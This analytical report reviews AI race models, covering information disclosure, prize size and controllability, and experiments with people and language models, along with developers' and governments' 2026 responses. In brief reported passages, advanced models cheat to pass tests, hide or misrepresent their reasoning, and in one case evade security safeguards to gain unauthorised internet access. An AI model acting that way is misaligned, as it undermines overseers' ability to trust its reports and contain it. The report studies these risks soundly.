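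They use the atomic bomb to illustrate decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, American and British officials expected to succeed, and work was speeding up in secret. The war could also explain much of this, since the United States had joined it by then.

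These cases show that states sometimes respond to information in the ways the model describes, but they don't test whether the model predicts those responses better than other explanations. The model is about precautions and the chance of disaster, while the evidence is mostly about budgets, launch dates and stockpiles. Emery-Xu and colleagues also chose the cases themselves, with only one for each combination of knowledge and distance. A test would need many races, with separate measurements of what each side knew and how much safety it gave up. Emery-Xu and colleagues call the cases illustrations, and in their Forum summary they warn readers against relying too much on any one model, including their own.

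### How the believed danger changes the answer

This report's extension combines the three information levels with *a*, the danger of cutting corners. The winner keeps control with probability 1 − *a*(1 − *s*), as in the earlier analysis of risk compensation. There are two teams, enmity and μ are both 1, and the team with the higher score always wins.

When teams have no information, the earlier formula gives a risk of 1 − *a*/2 if *a* is at least 2/3, and a risk of *a* if it is smaller.

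When teams know each other's capabilities, the laggard is willing to drop all its precautions to win, because it gets nothing from a rival's victory. Its precautions can't go below zero, so the leader still wins if its own precautions are no greater than its lead, and it chooses the maximum, *s* = Δ. Two capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1 are one third apart on average, so the average risk is *a*(1 − 1/3), or 2*a*/3.

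Disclosing capabilities therefore raises the risk when

2*a*/3 > 1 − *a*/2, which means *a* > 6/7.

With private information, a team takes no precautions if its capability *x* is below *b* = (1 − *a*)/*a*. Above that threshold, its level of precaution is (*x* − *b*)²/(2*x*). The risk is *a*[1 − (1 − *b*)³/3] when *a* is at least one half.

| Danger of cutting corners, *a* | No information | Private | Public |
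|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 55% | 69% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 69% | 53% |
| 2/3 | 67% | 64% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 33% |

If carelessness is nearly always fatal, the race is safest when teams don't know who is ahead. If carelessness is less dangerous, public information is safest, because teams that don't know who is ahead take fewer precautions when the technology is safer. When capabilities are public, the leader's precautions depend only on its lead, so reduced caution doesn't offset the benefit of safer technology.

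Disclosure also makes this race safer when teams are overconfident. In the earlier example, where both teams believe *a* is 0.7 when it is really 1, the risk is about 93 per cent with no information. With public information, the leader's precautions still equal its lead, and the risk is 67 per cent.

The threshold of 6/7 applies only to this special case. Disclosure is more dangerous than ignorance once *a* exceeds about 0.71 when μ is 2, 0.92 when μ is 0.5, and about 0.77 when μ is 1 but enmity is 0.8. Lower enmity also brings back some risk compensation in the public race, because the leader no longer has to assume that its rival will drop every precaution. Nobody has solved this extension with luck included, and luck matters a great deal in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues.

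A shared ceiling on control lowers the chance of a safe outcome by the same proportion in all three situations, so, unlike *a*, it can't change which one is safest. When enmity is 1 and μ is 2, a ceiling of 0.7 raises the risks from 0, 33 and 42 per cent to 30, 53 and 59 per cent.

### News about the danger and news about a rival

Learning how capable a rival is can have the opposite effect from learning how dangerous the technology is. Suppose *a* is 1 but both teams in the extended game believe it is 0.8, with enmity and μ still at 1.

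| What the teams learn | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% |
| Each other's capabilities | 67% |
| The true danger | 50% |
| Both | 67% |

The best policy here is to publish the evidence of danger and keep capabilities secret. If the teams already know the true danger, telling them who is ahead as well raises the risk from 50 to 67 per cent.

In practice, a safety warning may also reveal how capable a laboratory is. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that discovers a dangerous capability in its own system and can publish proof of it. The warning helps outsiders defend themselves, but a competitor can also infer from it that the laboratory is probably advanced, since dangerous capabilities turn up more often in advanced projects.

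In Ding's numerical example, the competitor initially expects to lose 1.4 by accelerating its research. A warning adds 2.4 to the loss it expects from accidents if it accelerates. If laboratories always reported what they found, the warning would also add 4.8 to the commercial gain the competitor expects from catching up. The competitor would then expect to gain 1 by accelerating, even though it fully believed the warning.

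The result depends on how dangerous the competitor thinks accelerating is. In the example, when a hazard is confirmed, accelerating adds another three percentage points to the chance of an accident. If it added four or more, the competitor would never respond to a warning by accelerating.

Laboratories can also choose whether to report. An advanced laboratory has more to lose if its competitor speeds up, so it stays silent more often. The competitor knows this and treats a voluntary warning as weaker evidence of progress than a compulsory report. If there is no outside reward for reporting, the competitor accelerates after about 11 per cent of warnings, but the warnings still reduce the overall risk of an accident. Ding proves that this result holds in general in the model if the laboratory's only benefit from reporting is a lower chance of an accident that would harm both laboratories.

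A moderate subsidy for reporting produces more warnings from laboratories and lowers the risk further, but a large one leads the competitor to accelerate after every warning, and the total risk rises. Letting laboratories report confidentially to defenders works better. At one level of subsidy, adding this channel cuts the competitor's rate of acceleration after public warnings from 61 to 8 per cent and makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large.

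Ding points to Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. Anthropic also published the model's test scores, so competitors didn't have to infer its progress from the warning. OpenAI reported that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Ding considers this clearer evidence of a response to progress alone.

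As in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, the effect of learning about a rival depends on how far ahead the rival is. Ding assumes that the competitor still has a chance to catch up. If the laboratory's lead were too large to overcome, news of its progress would discourage the competitor.

### Knowing whether a rival has slowed down

A team may know how capable its rival was last year but not what the rival is doing now. When two teams have agreed to hold back, knowing what the other is doing now can matter more than knowing its initial capabilities, because each team wants to know whether the other has broken the agreement.

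In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, firms facing an intermediate hazard keep holding back only if they can't keep new models secret for too long. If the hazard in the earlier example is constant instead of rising, firms can sustain restraint with a period of secrecy about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators such as METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, inside firms to track models before release. This openness is most useful when firms consider the danger serious but not overwhelming.

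In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh ask how quickly a firm must learn that its rival has stopped for good. With a discount rate of 0.1 and a hazard of 1 per unit of time, racing forever can be an equilibrium if the news takes more than 15 units on average to arrive. At a hazard of 0.6, the threshold falls to 7 units. When firms see less danger, the news must arrive faster to make stopping first worthwhile.

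Faster news can also do harm if the firms distrust each other. Suppose the hazard is again 1 and each firm sees only an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational and would ever stop. If news takes more than about 2.3 units on average, two rational firms can both stop immediately, because waiting to see whether the other has stopped would be too dangerous. If news is faster than that, each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, and neither gains by stopping first unless the average delay is below about 0.6. Between those two delays, both firms keep racing until disaster, although each would stop if it knew that the other had.

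## Whether the size of the prize and the chance of control are independent

Most race models treat the value of winning and the chance of keeping control as separate numbers. Roussel and colleagues can change the winner's advantage, *W*, without changing the safety level, *s*, and Abraham and colleagues assume in their RAND model that rewards and costs are independent. A modeller can therefore make the prize ten times larger without making the system that provides it any harder to control.

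Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a larger prize brings greater danger. They are responding to the proposal that the United States should race to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far exceed humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They accept its assumptions and work out what else follows from them. A race is worth running only if the winner's system could overpower rival states. If control failed, a system that powerful would also threaten the state that built it. To gain so much power before rivals could respond, AI would have to improve so fast that its builders would have little time to learn to control it.

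Katzke and Futerman claim that a loss of control is more likely if superintelligence would be decisive than if it would not, but they take no position on how likely a loss of control is.

### Whether only a decisive advantage is worth a race

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner compares superintelligence with the technology that won the Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 soldiers, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner expects a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to be as decisive, even against a nuclear power. He thinks a lead of a few months might be enough if AI progress became explosive.

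Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) agree in *Against racing to AGI* that a race makes little sense without such a prize. They point out that GDP has no finishing line, so countries don't race for it. If the winner can't dominate the losers, the losers may still catch up.

The formal models don't support so strict a condition. Suppose that two equal states in Roussel and colleagues' model face a 15 per cent danger of disaster from racing, that a disaster is worth zero, and that a lone racer has an 82 per cent chance of winning. Each state then has a reason to break a mutual pause once *W* exceeds about 0.39. At a *W* of 1 the loser would get nothing, so a prize well short of domination is enough. Companies also compete for profits that wouldn't let them overpower anybody.

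It is also uncertain whether any leader could gain a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a decisive advantage might require a lead of many steps in capability, and that rivals could steal the leading model or sabotage the project before the gap grew that large. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that James Fearon, a contributor to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. A RAND report contrasts the view that early leads erode as rivals invest and imitate with the view that AGI could let a leader entrench its position permanently.

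Mateusz, writing for Convergence Analysis, the organisation where Katzke works, notes that the United States failed to get its way in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far more powerful than its opponents, which is a reason to doubt the size of the prize. A decisive prize would imply a grave danger, but the danger could exist without the prize. Mateusz adds that an AI system might be able to take over or destabilise civilisation without being able to reliably change the balance between states in anyone's favour.

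### A worse failure and a likelier one

Katzke and Futerman say that the power of a decisive system makes losing control of it both worse and more likely. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) similarly distinguishes the probability that somebody deploys a misaligned system from the harm that would follow. Of the two, only a higher probability lowers believed controllability.

The claim that failure would be worse seems true by definition only if the power lies in the system itself, since a system that could defeat every army could then defeat its builder's. In *Superalignment*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner suggests keeping superintelligence in an isolated research environment and deploying only the technologies it invents, such as more limited autonomous weapons. A state might then win a war without giving the superintelligence command of anything. But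 he thinks a true superintelligence could probably get around almost any security measure, and he expects circumstances to push states into using it more widely fairly soon. Isolation would therefore make a catastrophe after a failure less certain, but would not rule it out.

In Papenhausen's model, a worse failure makes a mutual pause easier to sustain only if the loss from doom grows faster than the prize for winning. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the pause becomes stable at a 10 per cent chance of doom. If both the prize and the loss double, the threshold is still 10 per cent. If only the prize doubles, perhaps because extinction was already as bad as anything could be, the threshold rises to 18 per cent.

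### Why rapid progress makes control harder

To be decisive, a system would have to beat rival AI systems as well as armies. If AI improved gradually, those rivals would be nearly as capable as the leader. Katzke and Futerman infer that a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap, such as one caused by AI systems that improve their own successors. Methods that controlled one generation might fail on the next, much more capable generation, and researchers would have very little time to find new methods.

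Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to win the race, agrees about this danger. He thinks AI could go from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman in less than a year. Developers train current models partly by having people rate the models' answers, and this method stops working when people can no longer judge those answers. If progress were slow, developers could learn from minor failures, but in a rapid transition the first serious failure might be catastrophic. Systems might also stop reasoning in English, which would make their plans harder to read. Aschenbrenner still thinks the technical problem is solvable.

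Katzke and Futerman add that competition takes resources away from safety research. Race models already include this effect, because teams in them can cut their precautions. The models omit the possibility that a decisive system might be harder to control even with full precautions, in which case the control ceiling, *q*, would fall as the prize grew. A lower shared ceiling would leave precautions in the 2013 game unchanged, but it could make both teams prefer an agreement to stop.

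The weakest part of the argument is the link between a decisive advantage and rapid progress. The gap between a leader and a follower depends on the length of the lead as well as the pace of progress. If progress is steady, a country two years ahead has the same advantage as a country two months ahead whose technology improves 12 times as fast. A country with a long lead could therefore win a large prize while progressing slowly enough to leave time for safety.

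Katzke and Futerman consider this gradual route unlikely because rivals would see defeat coming early enough to spy on the leader or attack it, and because gradual advances tend to spread across borders. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* explores how the leading country might gain a decisive advantage through economic growth alone, but sets aside whether other countries would intervene.

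A commenter on the LessWrong version argues that ideas leak at human speed, so a country advancing 100 times faster than normal could stay ahead of the leaks. If so, the lead would last, but the rapid progress that preserved it would also make control harder. Theft might still close the gap, because a thief who copied a trained model would get all its capabilities at once. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that AI companies could not yet stop well-resourced states from stealing models.

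### Whether a lead can buy safety

Aschenbrenner's main answer to the danger is for the United States to build a lead long enough to "cash in" part of it. He expects that with a two-month lead it would race through the most dangerous period without stopping, but that with a two-year lead it could spend six months on safety and still be ahead. Dario Amodei similarly suggested to ChinaTalk that a country two years ahead of China might spend six months on safety. He wants export controls to create that lead, though he conceded that the plan might be futile.

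Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should not squander it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the American advantage over China at about tenfold in November 2025. If the leader can use some of its lead to work on safety, a longer lead raises both the winner's advantage and the chance of control, which is the opposite of the relationship Katzke and Futerman describe.

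Aschenbrenner also expects AI to help with alignment, which means making AI systems act as their developers intend. Researchers would first align systems somewhat more capable than people, then have millions of copies work on aligning their successors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include this among the best arguments for racing, since alignment researchers may need advanced models to study and to work with.

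They reply that racing leaves less time for safety research. If it doubles the speed of development, each generation of AI spends half as long at the frontier. Suppose a model would otherwise be the most advanced for 12 months, with a fifth of the available computing power going to safety research. If racing cuts that period to six months, the developer would have to devote two fifths to safety to do the same amount of work, while competition pressed it to devote less. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith raises the related worry that AI may become broadly useful for science too late in an intelligence explosion, when researchers have already lost much of the time they needed.

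Racing may also fail to produce a lead. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think governments were already racing to AGI, and they warned that an American sprint could provoke a Chinese one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which they wrote with Matthew Rendall in October 2026, still finds no clear public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. If an American sprint drew China in, it could shorten the lead that was supposed to give time for safety work.

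The October paper objects that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes both that China would not attack before the United States achieved superintelligence and that Washington would want to use its lead for safety. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that no laboratory had shown much willingness to make sacrifices for safety. These objections show that a lead's effect on control depends on who holds it and what they do with it, not that a lead is useless.

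A country can also share safety methods even if it has no lead over its rivals. No state benefits when a rival loses control of superintelligence, so Rendall and his co-authors argue that each has a reason to share any solutions it finds. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate their case with payoffs that they revise as they go. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. The added risks lower mutual racing to 1, which leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma. They then lower racing alone to 3, partly because a leader that loses control also loses the prize, but racing is still at least as good as restraint whatever the rival does. The game becomes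 a stag hunt only when they raise mutual restraint to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation and deterrence. They ask readers to consider only the order of the payoffs, but with that order, the link between prize and control is not enough to make restraint the better choice.

### When a middling prize is worth the most

Suppose control becomes harder as the prize grows. A state can aim for a prize of any size from 0 to 100, and its chance of control starts at 100% and falls by one percentage point for each point of the prize. If it loses control, its payoff is −20. If it aims for a prize of 40, its expected gain is 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 20 = 16.

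| Size of the prize | Chance of control | Expected gain | Expected gain if control stayed at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 7 | 7 |
| 20 | 80% | 12 | 16 |
| 40 | 60% | 16 | 34 |
| 60 | 40% | 12 | 52 |
| 80 | 20% | 0 | 70 |
| 100 | 0% | −20 | 88 |

The expected gain peaks at a prize of 40. In a model that kept the chance of control at 90 per cent, the best choice would be the largest prize available, which in this example is certain to end in disaster.

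Larger losses from failure would not create this peak on their own. Suppose the chance of control stays at 90 per cent and the loss from failure is always half the prize. The expected gain is then 0.85 times the prize, so a larger prize is always better.

Now suppose the state has a lead, and using it for safety work halves the risk of losing control at every size of prize. If the state still aimed for a prize of 40, its risk would fall from 40 to 20 per cent. But its best choice is now a prize of 90, where the risk is 45 per cent. In this example, Aschenbrenner is right that a lead makes any given system safer, but a state that uses its lead to maximise its expected gain takes more risk than it would without one.

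Competition can remove the peak. Suppose two states choose their targets, the one that aims higher always wins, a rival's victory is worth nothing, and a disaster lowers each state's payoff by 20. Whenever they aim for the same prize, either can gain by aiming slightly higher, as long as any chance of control remains. Both therefore end up aiming for 100, where disaster is certain. They do this even though they know the largest prizes are the hardest to control, because neither can do better by aiming lower alone.

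An agreement not to build could stop the states from racing. If the agreement is worth 0 to each state, a state that broke it alone could aim for a prize of 40 and expect to gain 16, so the agreement would be unstable. But if only a decisive advantage, meaning a prize above 80, had any value, a state that broke the agreement would expect to lose. Katzke and Futerman's conclusion that a race defeats itself therefore depends heavily on their claim that only a decisive advantage is worth racing for.

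Even if the agreement would be stable, each state needs some trust in the other. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with what they call a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. With these payoffs, a state does better to hold back if it is at least 11 per cent sure that its rival will. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could support an agreement even if they were far from perfect.

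They also show how a state without an agreement might race despite the danger. In their example, the United States is 90 per cent confident that it could control superintelligence. It sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't, and it considers a Chinese victory as bad as a loss of control. Building carries a 10 per cent risk and waiting a 20 per cent risk, so it builds. If the rapid progress needed for a decisive advantage lowered its confidence to 75 per cent, building would carry a 25 per cent risk and waiting would be the better choice.

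## Evidence from experiments and from developers and governments

The models assume that racers weigh the danger of losing control against the value of winning and pick the option with the better average result. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people choose in such a race when the danger changes.

### People in a safe-or-unsafe race

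The rules come from a game that Han and three co-authors published in 2020. Two participants play rival companies. In each round, each chooses Safe, which moves them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moves them 1.5 steps. If both choose Safe, they earn 1 unit each, and if both choose Unsafe, they earn 2 each. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

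Only a winner can suffer a setback, which wipes out everything that player earned in the race. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the researchers set at 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds has a 30 per cent risk. The instructions explained this rule, and the screen showed each participant's current risk in every round.

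Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific. After dropouts, time-outs and failed comprehension tests, their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices from round two on |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would choose Safe more often at 90 per cent than at 60, but they found practically no difference. They later added a 10 per cent version, in which people chose Unsafe about eight percentage points more often, a difference of roughly a third of a standard deviation.

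Even that gap is uncertain. The test behind it assumes that the two members of a pair act independently, but they react to each other. A regression that accounts for this, and for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk, shows no significant difference between the risk levels. The three groups also took part on different dates and differed in make-up. South Africans were 69 per cent of the participants at the lowest risk level, 23 per cent at the middle one and 43 per cent at the highest.

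The rival's last move was a better predictor. In the simplest regression that includes it, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe. Someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 70 per cent of the time. In the researchers' preregistered model, which gives each pair its own baseline, the effect is smaller and narrowly misses statistical significance.

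The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, but this result is statistically significant only if the regression also includes the player's first move. By contrast, players who had just chosen Unsafe were estimated to be more likely to choose it again if they were ahead.

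In the same regression, raising the maximum risk from 10 to 90 per cent lowers the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 17 per cent, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. Being behind therefore looks somewhat more important than the level of risk, but the comparison is uneven because the researchers set the risk, whereas a player's position resulted from both players' earlier choices. For this reason, Fernández Domingos and Han describe the findings on position and on the rival's moves as exploratory associations, which don't establish that falling behind causes people to take risks.

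### Why the stated risk had so little effect

The rules may be part of the explanation. The table shows a player's expected earnings in a nine-round race against a rival that always chooses Safe.

| The player chooses Unsafe | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Once | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always | 109 | 49 | 12 |

A single Unsafe choice puts the player half a step ahead, which is enough to win the whole prize, and adds a risk of at most 10 per cent, so it is worthwhile at every risk level. The maximum risk matters much more for how often to choose Unsafe than for whether to choose it at all, and people seem to have adjusted how often they chose it too little. At a maximum of 90 per cent, a winner who chose Unsafe at the average rate had about an even chance of losing everything.

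The rules also let a player do fairly well by coming second. Suppose the maximum is 90 per cent and the rival always chooses Unsafe. A player who also always chooses Unsafe ties and expects about 7 units. A player who chooses Safe once and Unsafe in the other eight rounds finishes just behind, runs no risk and keeps 16.6 units.

Losing control of advanced AI would also harm those who lost the race. Fernández Domingos and Han list the absence of such shared harm as a limitation of their study. Their participants had no reason to fear a careless rival's victory beyond missing the prize, so the experiment leaves out much of what drives states to race in the formal models.

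The researchers also built a model in which players imitate strategies that earn more. With its standard settings, it predicts Unsafe choices 99, 98 and 2 per cent of the time at the three risk levels. The human participants were far less sensitive to risk than players in formal models usually are. To match their choices, the researchers had to assume that players hardly respond to earnings and often switch strategies at random.

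### Language models in the same race

Han and Fernández Domingos then joined a larger group that had language models play the game. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran 30 two-player races with each of seven models, each playing against itself. Five of the models came from OpenAI and Google, and two from Anthropic. The table gives rounded rates for the OpenAI and Google models and for people, ordered from most to least risk-taking.

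| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The Gemini models took fewer risks as the danger rose, while the two OpenAI models barely changed. Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply, choosing Unsafe on almost every move at the lowest risk level and on almost none at the highest. Each figure for a model comes from only ten races.

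Individual participants ranged from almost never choosing Unsafe to almost always choosing it, whereas each model's rate stayed within a narrow band. When Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns, they found all eleven among the people, but 95 per cent of GPT-5 nano's games fell into three. GPT-5.4 nano's average was nearly the same as people's, but its mix of behaviour was different.

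It isn't clear how well the models followed the game. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that is not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent. Showing it the arithmetic for the current round raised its rate of Unsafe choices from 52 to 61 per cent.

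Instructions about character had a much larger effect than the stated danger usually did. Pham and colleagues described the company's executive as anything from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-taking raised Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In the human experiment, participants' own attitude to risk, measured before the race by a choice among six gambles, had almost no relation to how they played.

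Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, using the two OpenAI models. Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 game predicts fewer precautions with every added team. GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five, while GPT-5.4 nano chose it 83 to 87 per cent of the time. The payoffs in each round also changed with the number of players, so the results are not a clean test of the prediction.

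### What a stated risk can reveal about belief

In both experiments, the experimenters told participants the true probability, so participants didn't have to estimate it. The results therefore provide evidence about how players respond to a known danger, but they can't show how confident a developer would become after reading ambiguous test results.

The experiments leave out beliefs about how rivals compare in their ability to keep control. Both players faced the same rule, so neither could think that only it could keep control, which is the belief behind the saviour premium. They also do not separate the control ceiling, which is the limit on what full precautions can achieve, from the danger of neglecting those precautions. A player who always chose Safe ran no risk, so the ceiling was 1 throughout.

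An experiment on belief would need to give players incomplete evidence about the danger, ask them for their estimates, and vary what they learn about their own technology separately from what they learn about their rival's.

If people hardly react when the stated maximum risk rises from 60 to 90 per cent, a similar change in real decision-makers' estimates may affect a race less than the models' equations imply. However, the players were members of the public with a few pounds at stake. Company boards and governments may react differently because they have advisers and far more to lose.

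### What Amodei and his critics believe about control

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes its central claim about the risks: "with the right choices, we can make them very small". Amodei argues that the size of the danger depends heavily on the people who build AI and the societies that govern it.

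In the race models' terms, Amodei is describing a high control ceiling and a serious danger of cutting corners, and his proposals fit that combination. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that he considers stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but wants to slow it enough to get through the most dangerous period safely. Someone who believed the ceiling was low would have more reason to prefer an agreement to stop.

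In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that making the risk very small would require many years of slower development. He doesn't think researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. He recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate with China. Despite his pessimism about control, he would resume development if China proved determined to race whatever happened, but as slowly as possible without losing.

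Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. The 2013 game doesn't explain this promise, because a team in that game has no reason to act differently when it lowers its estimate of a shared ceiling on safety. The promise would make sense if the company minded causing a disaster more than suffering one caused by a rival.

None of this evidence gives a probability of doom. Commenters on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) offered different figures for Amodei's own estimate. One recalled that he had repeatedly put the chance of doom at 15 to 25 per cent. Another guessed that he would put it very low, possibly under 1 per cent, if Anthropic reached superintelligence first with him in charge. Both could be right, because an overall estimate includes the chance that someone else gets there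 first.

### Disagreement inside the companies

Formal race models give each team a single belief, but employees of the same company can disagree. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal AI models. In internal tests, researchers had found these models "difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control". Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

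The sources gave technical reasons for their doubts. Training rewards models for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating to pass. Researchers used to watch for this by reading the models' written reasoning, but the most advanced systems have sometimes hidden or misrepresented their reasoning.

Two dozen sources are not a survey, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. A larger sign of concern came in the summer, when over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter. According to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the letter urged Washington to back international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories could support this request while holding quite different views on how likely a loss of control is.

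If staff and executives disagree, only the beliefs of whoever sets the pace matter in the models. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared they would put profit first. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt it, and OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

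Some people may also not see a loss of control as a disaster. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems safely instead of fighting to keep it. Others strongly dispute this view, and Amodei rejected it and objected to the reporting. In the models, losing control is the worst outcome for everyone, but a racer who disagreed might go ahead even while expecting it.

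### Governments

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published a warning that in an "intelligence explosion", when AI improves very rapidly, AI systems might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese AI policy, judged that no outlet this authoritative had used stronger language on existential risk. But the essay doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view.

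Chinese concern predates that essay. The Straits Times reported in September 2026, in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, that Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers were warning about.

The day after meeting Xi Jinping in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. His Treasury secretary said both sides wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. China's short record of the meeting adds little detail. Two governments could agree on such rules because they fear losing control of AI, or because each fears what the other's weapons might do.

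Chinese companies talk openly about AI that improves itself. Zhipu, for example, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". *Trump on superintelligence* reports the impression that Chinese firms increasingly expect AI to match people but don't yet expect it to far surpass them. If so, their speed doesn't show that they think superintelligence is controllable, because they may not be thinking about superintelligence at all.

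### Whether the race has slowed

If developers' stated fears reflect their beliefs, and those beliefs affect their behaviour, they should have slowed down in 2026, and some did. In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to work that includes alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones.

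The effect of these steps depends on what we measure. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But research continues while pretraining is delayed. In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

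The same group expects waiting periods to have a larger effect, because they apply to every new AI model instead of once. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate how such a period would affect when superintelligence arrives.

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
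|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

The first two columns give Lifland's median estimates. In the second row, these estimates are for waits of 60 to 90 days, the range Amodei wants the law to require. Gould and Bostock explain that a wait has a limited effect because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. All the estimates assume that developers keep to the waits throughout a period of very rapid progress.

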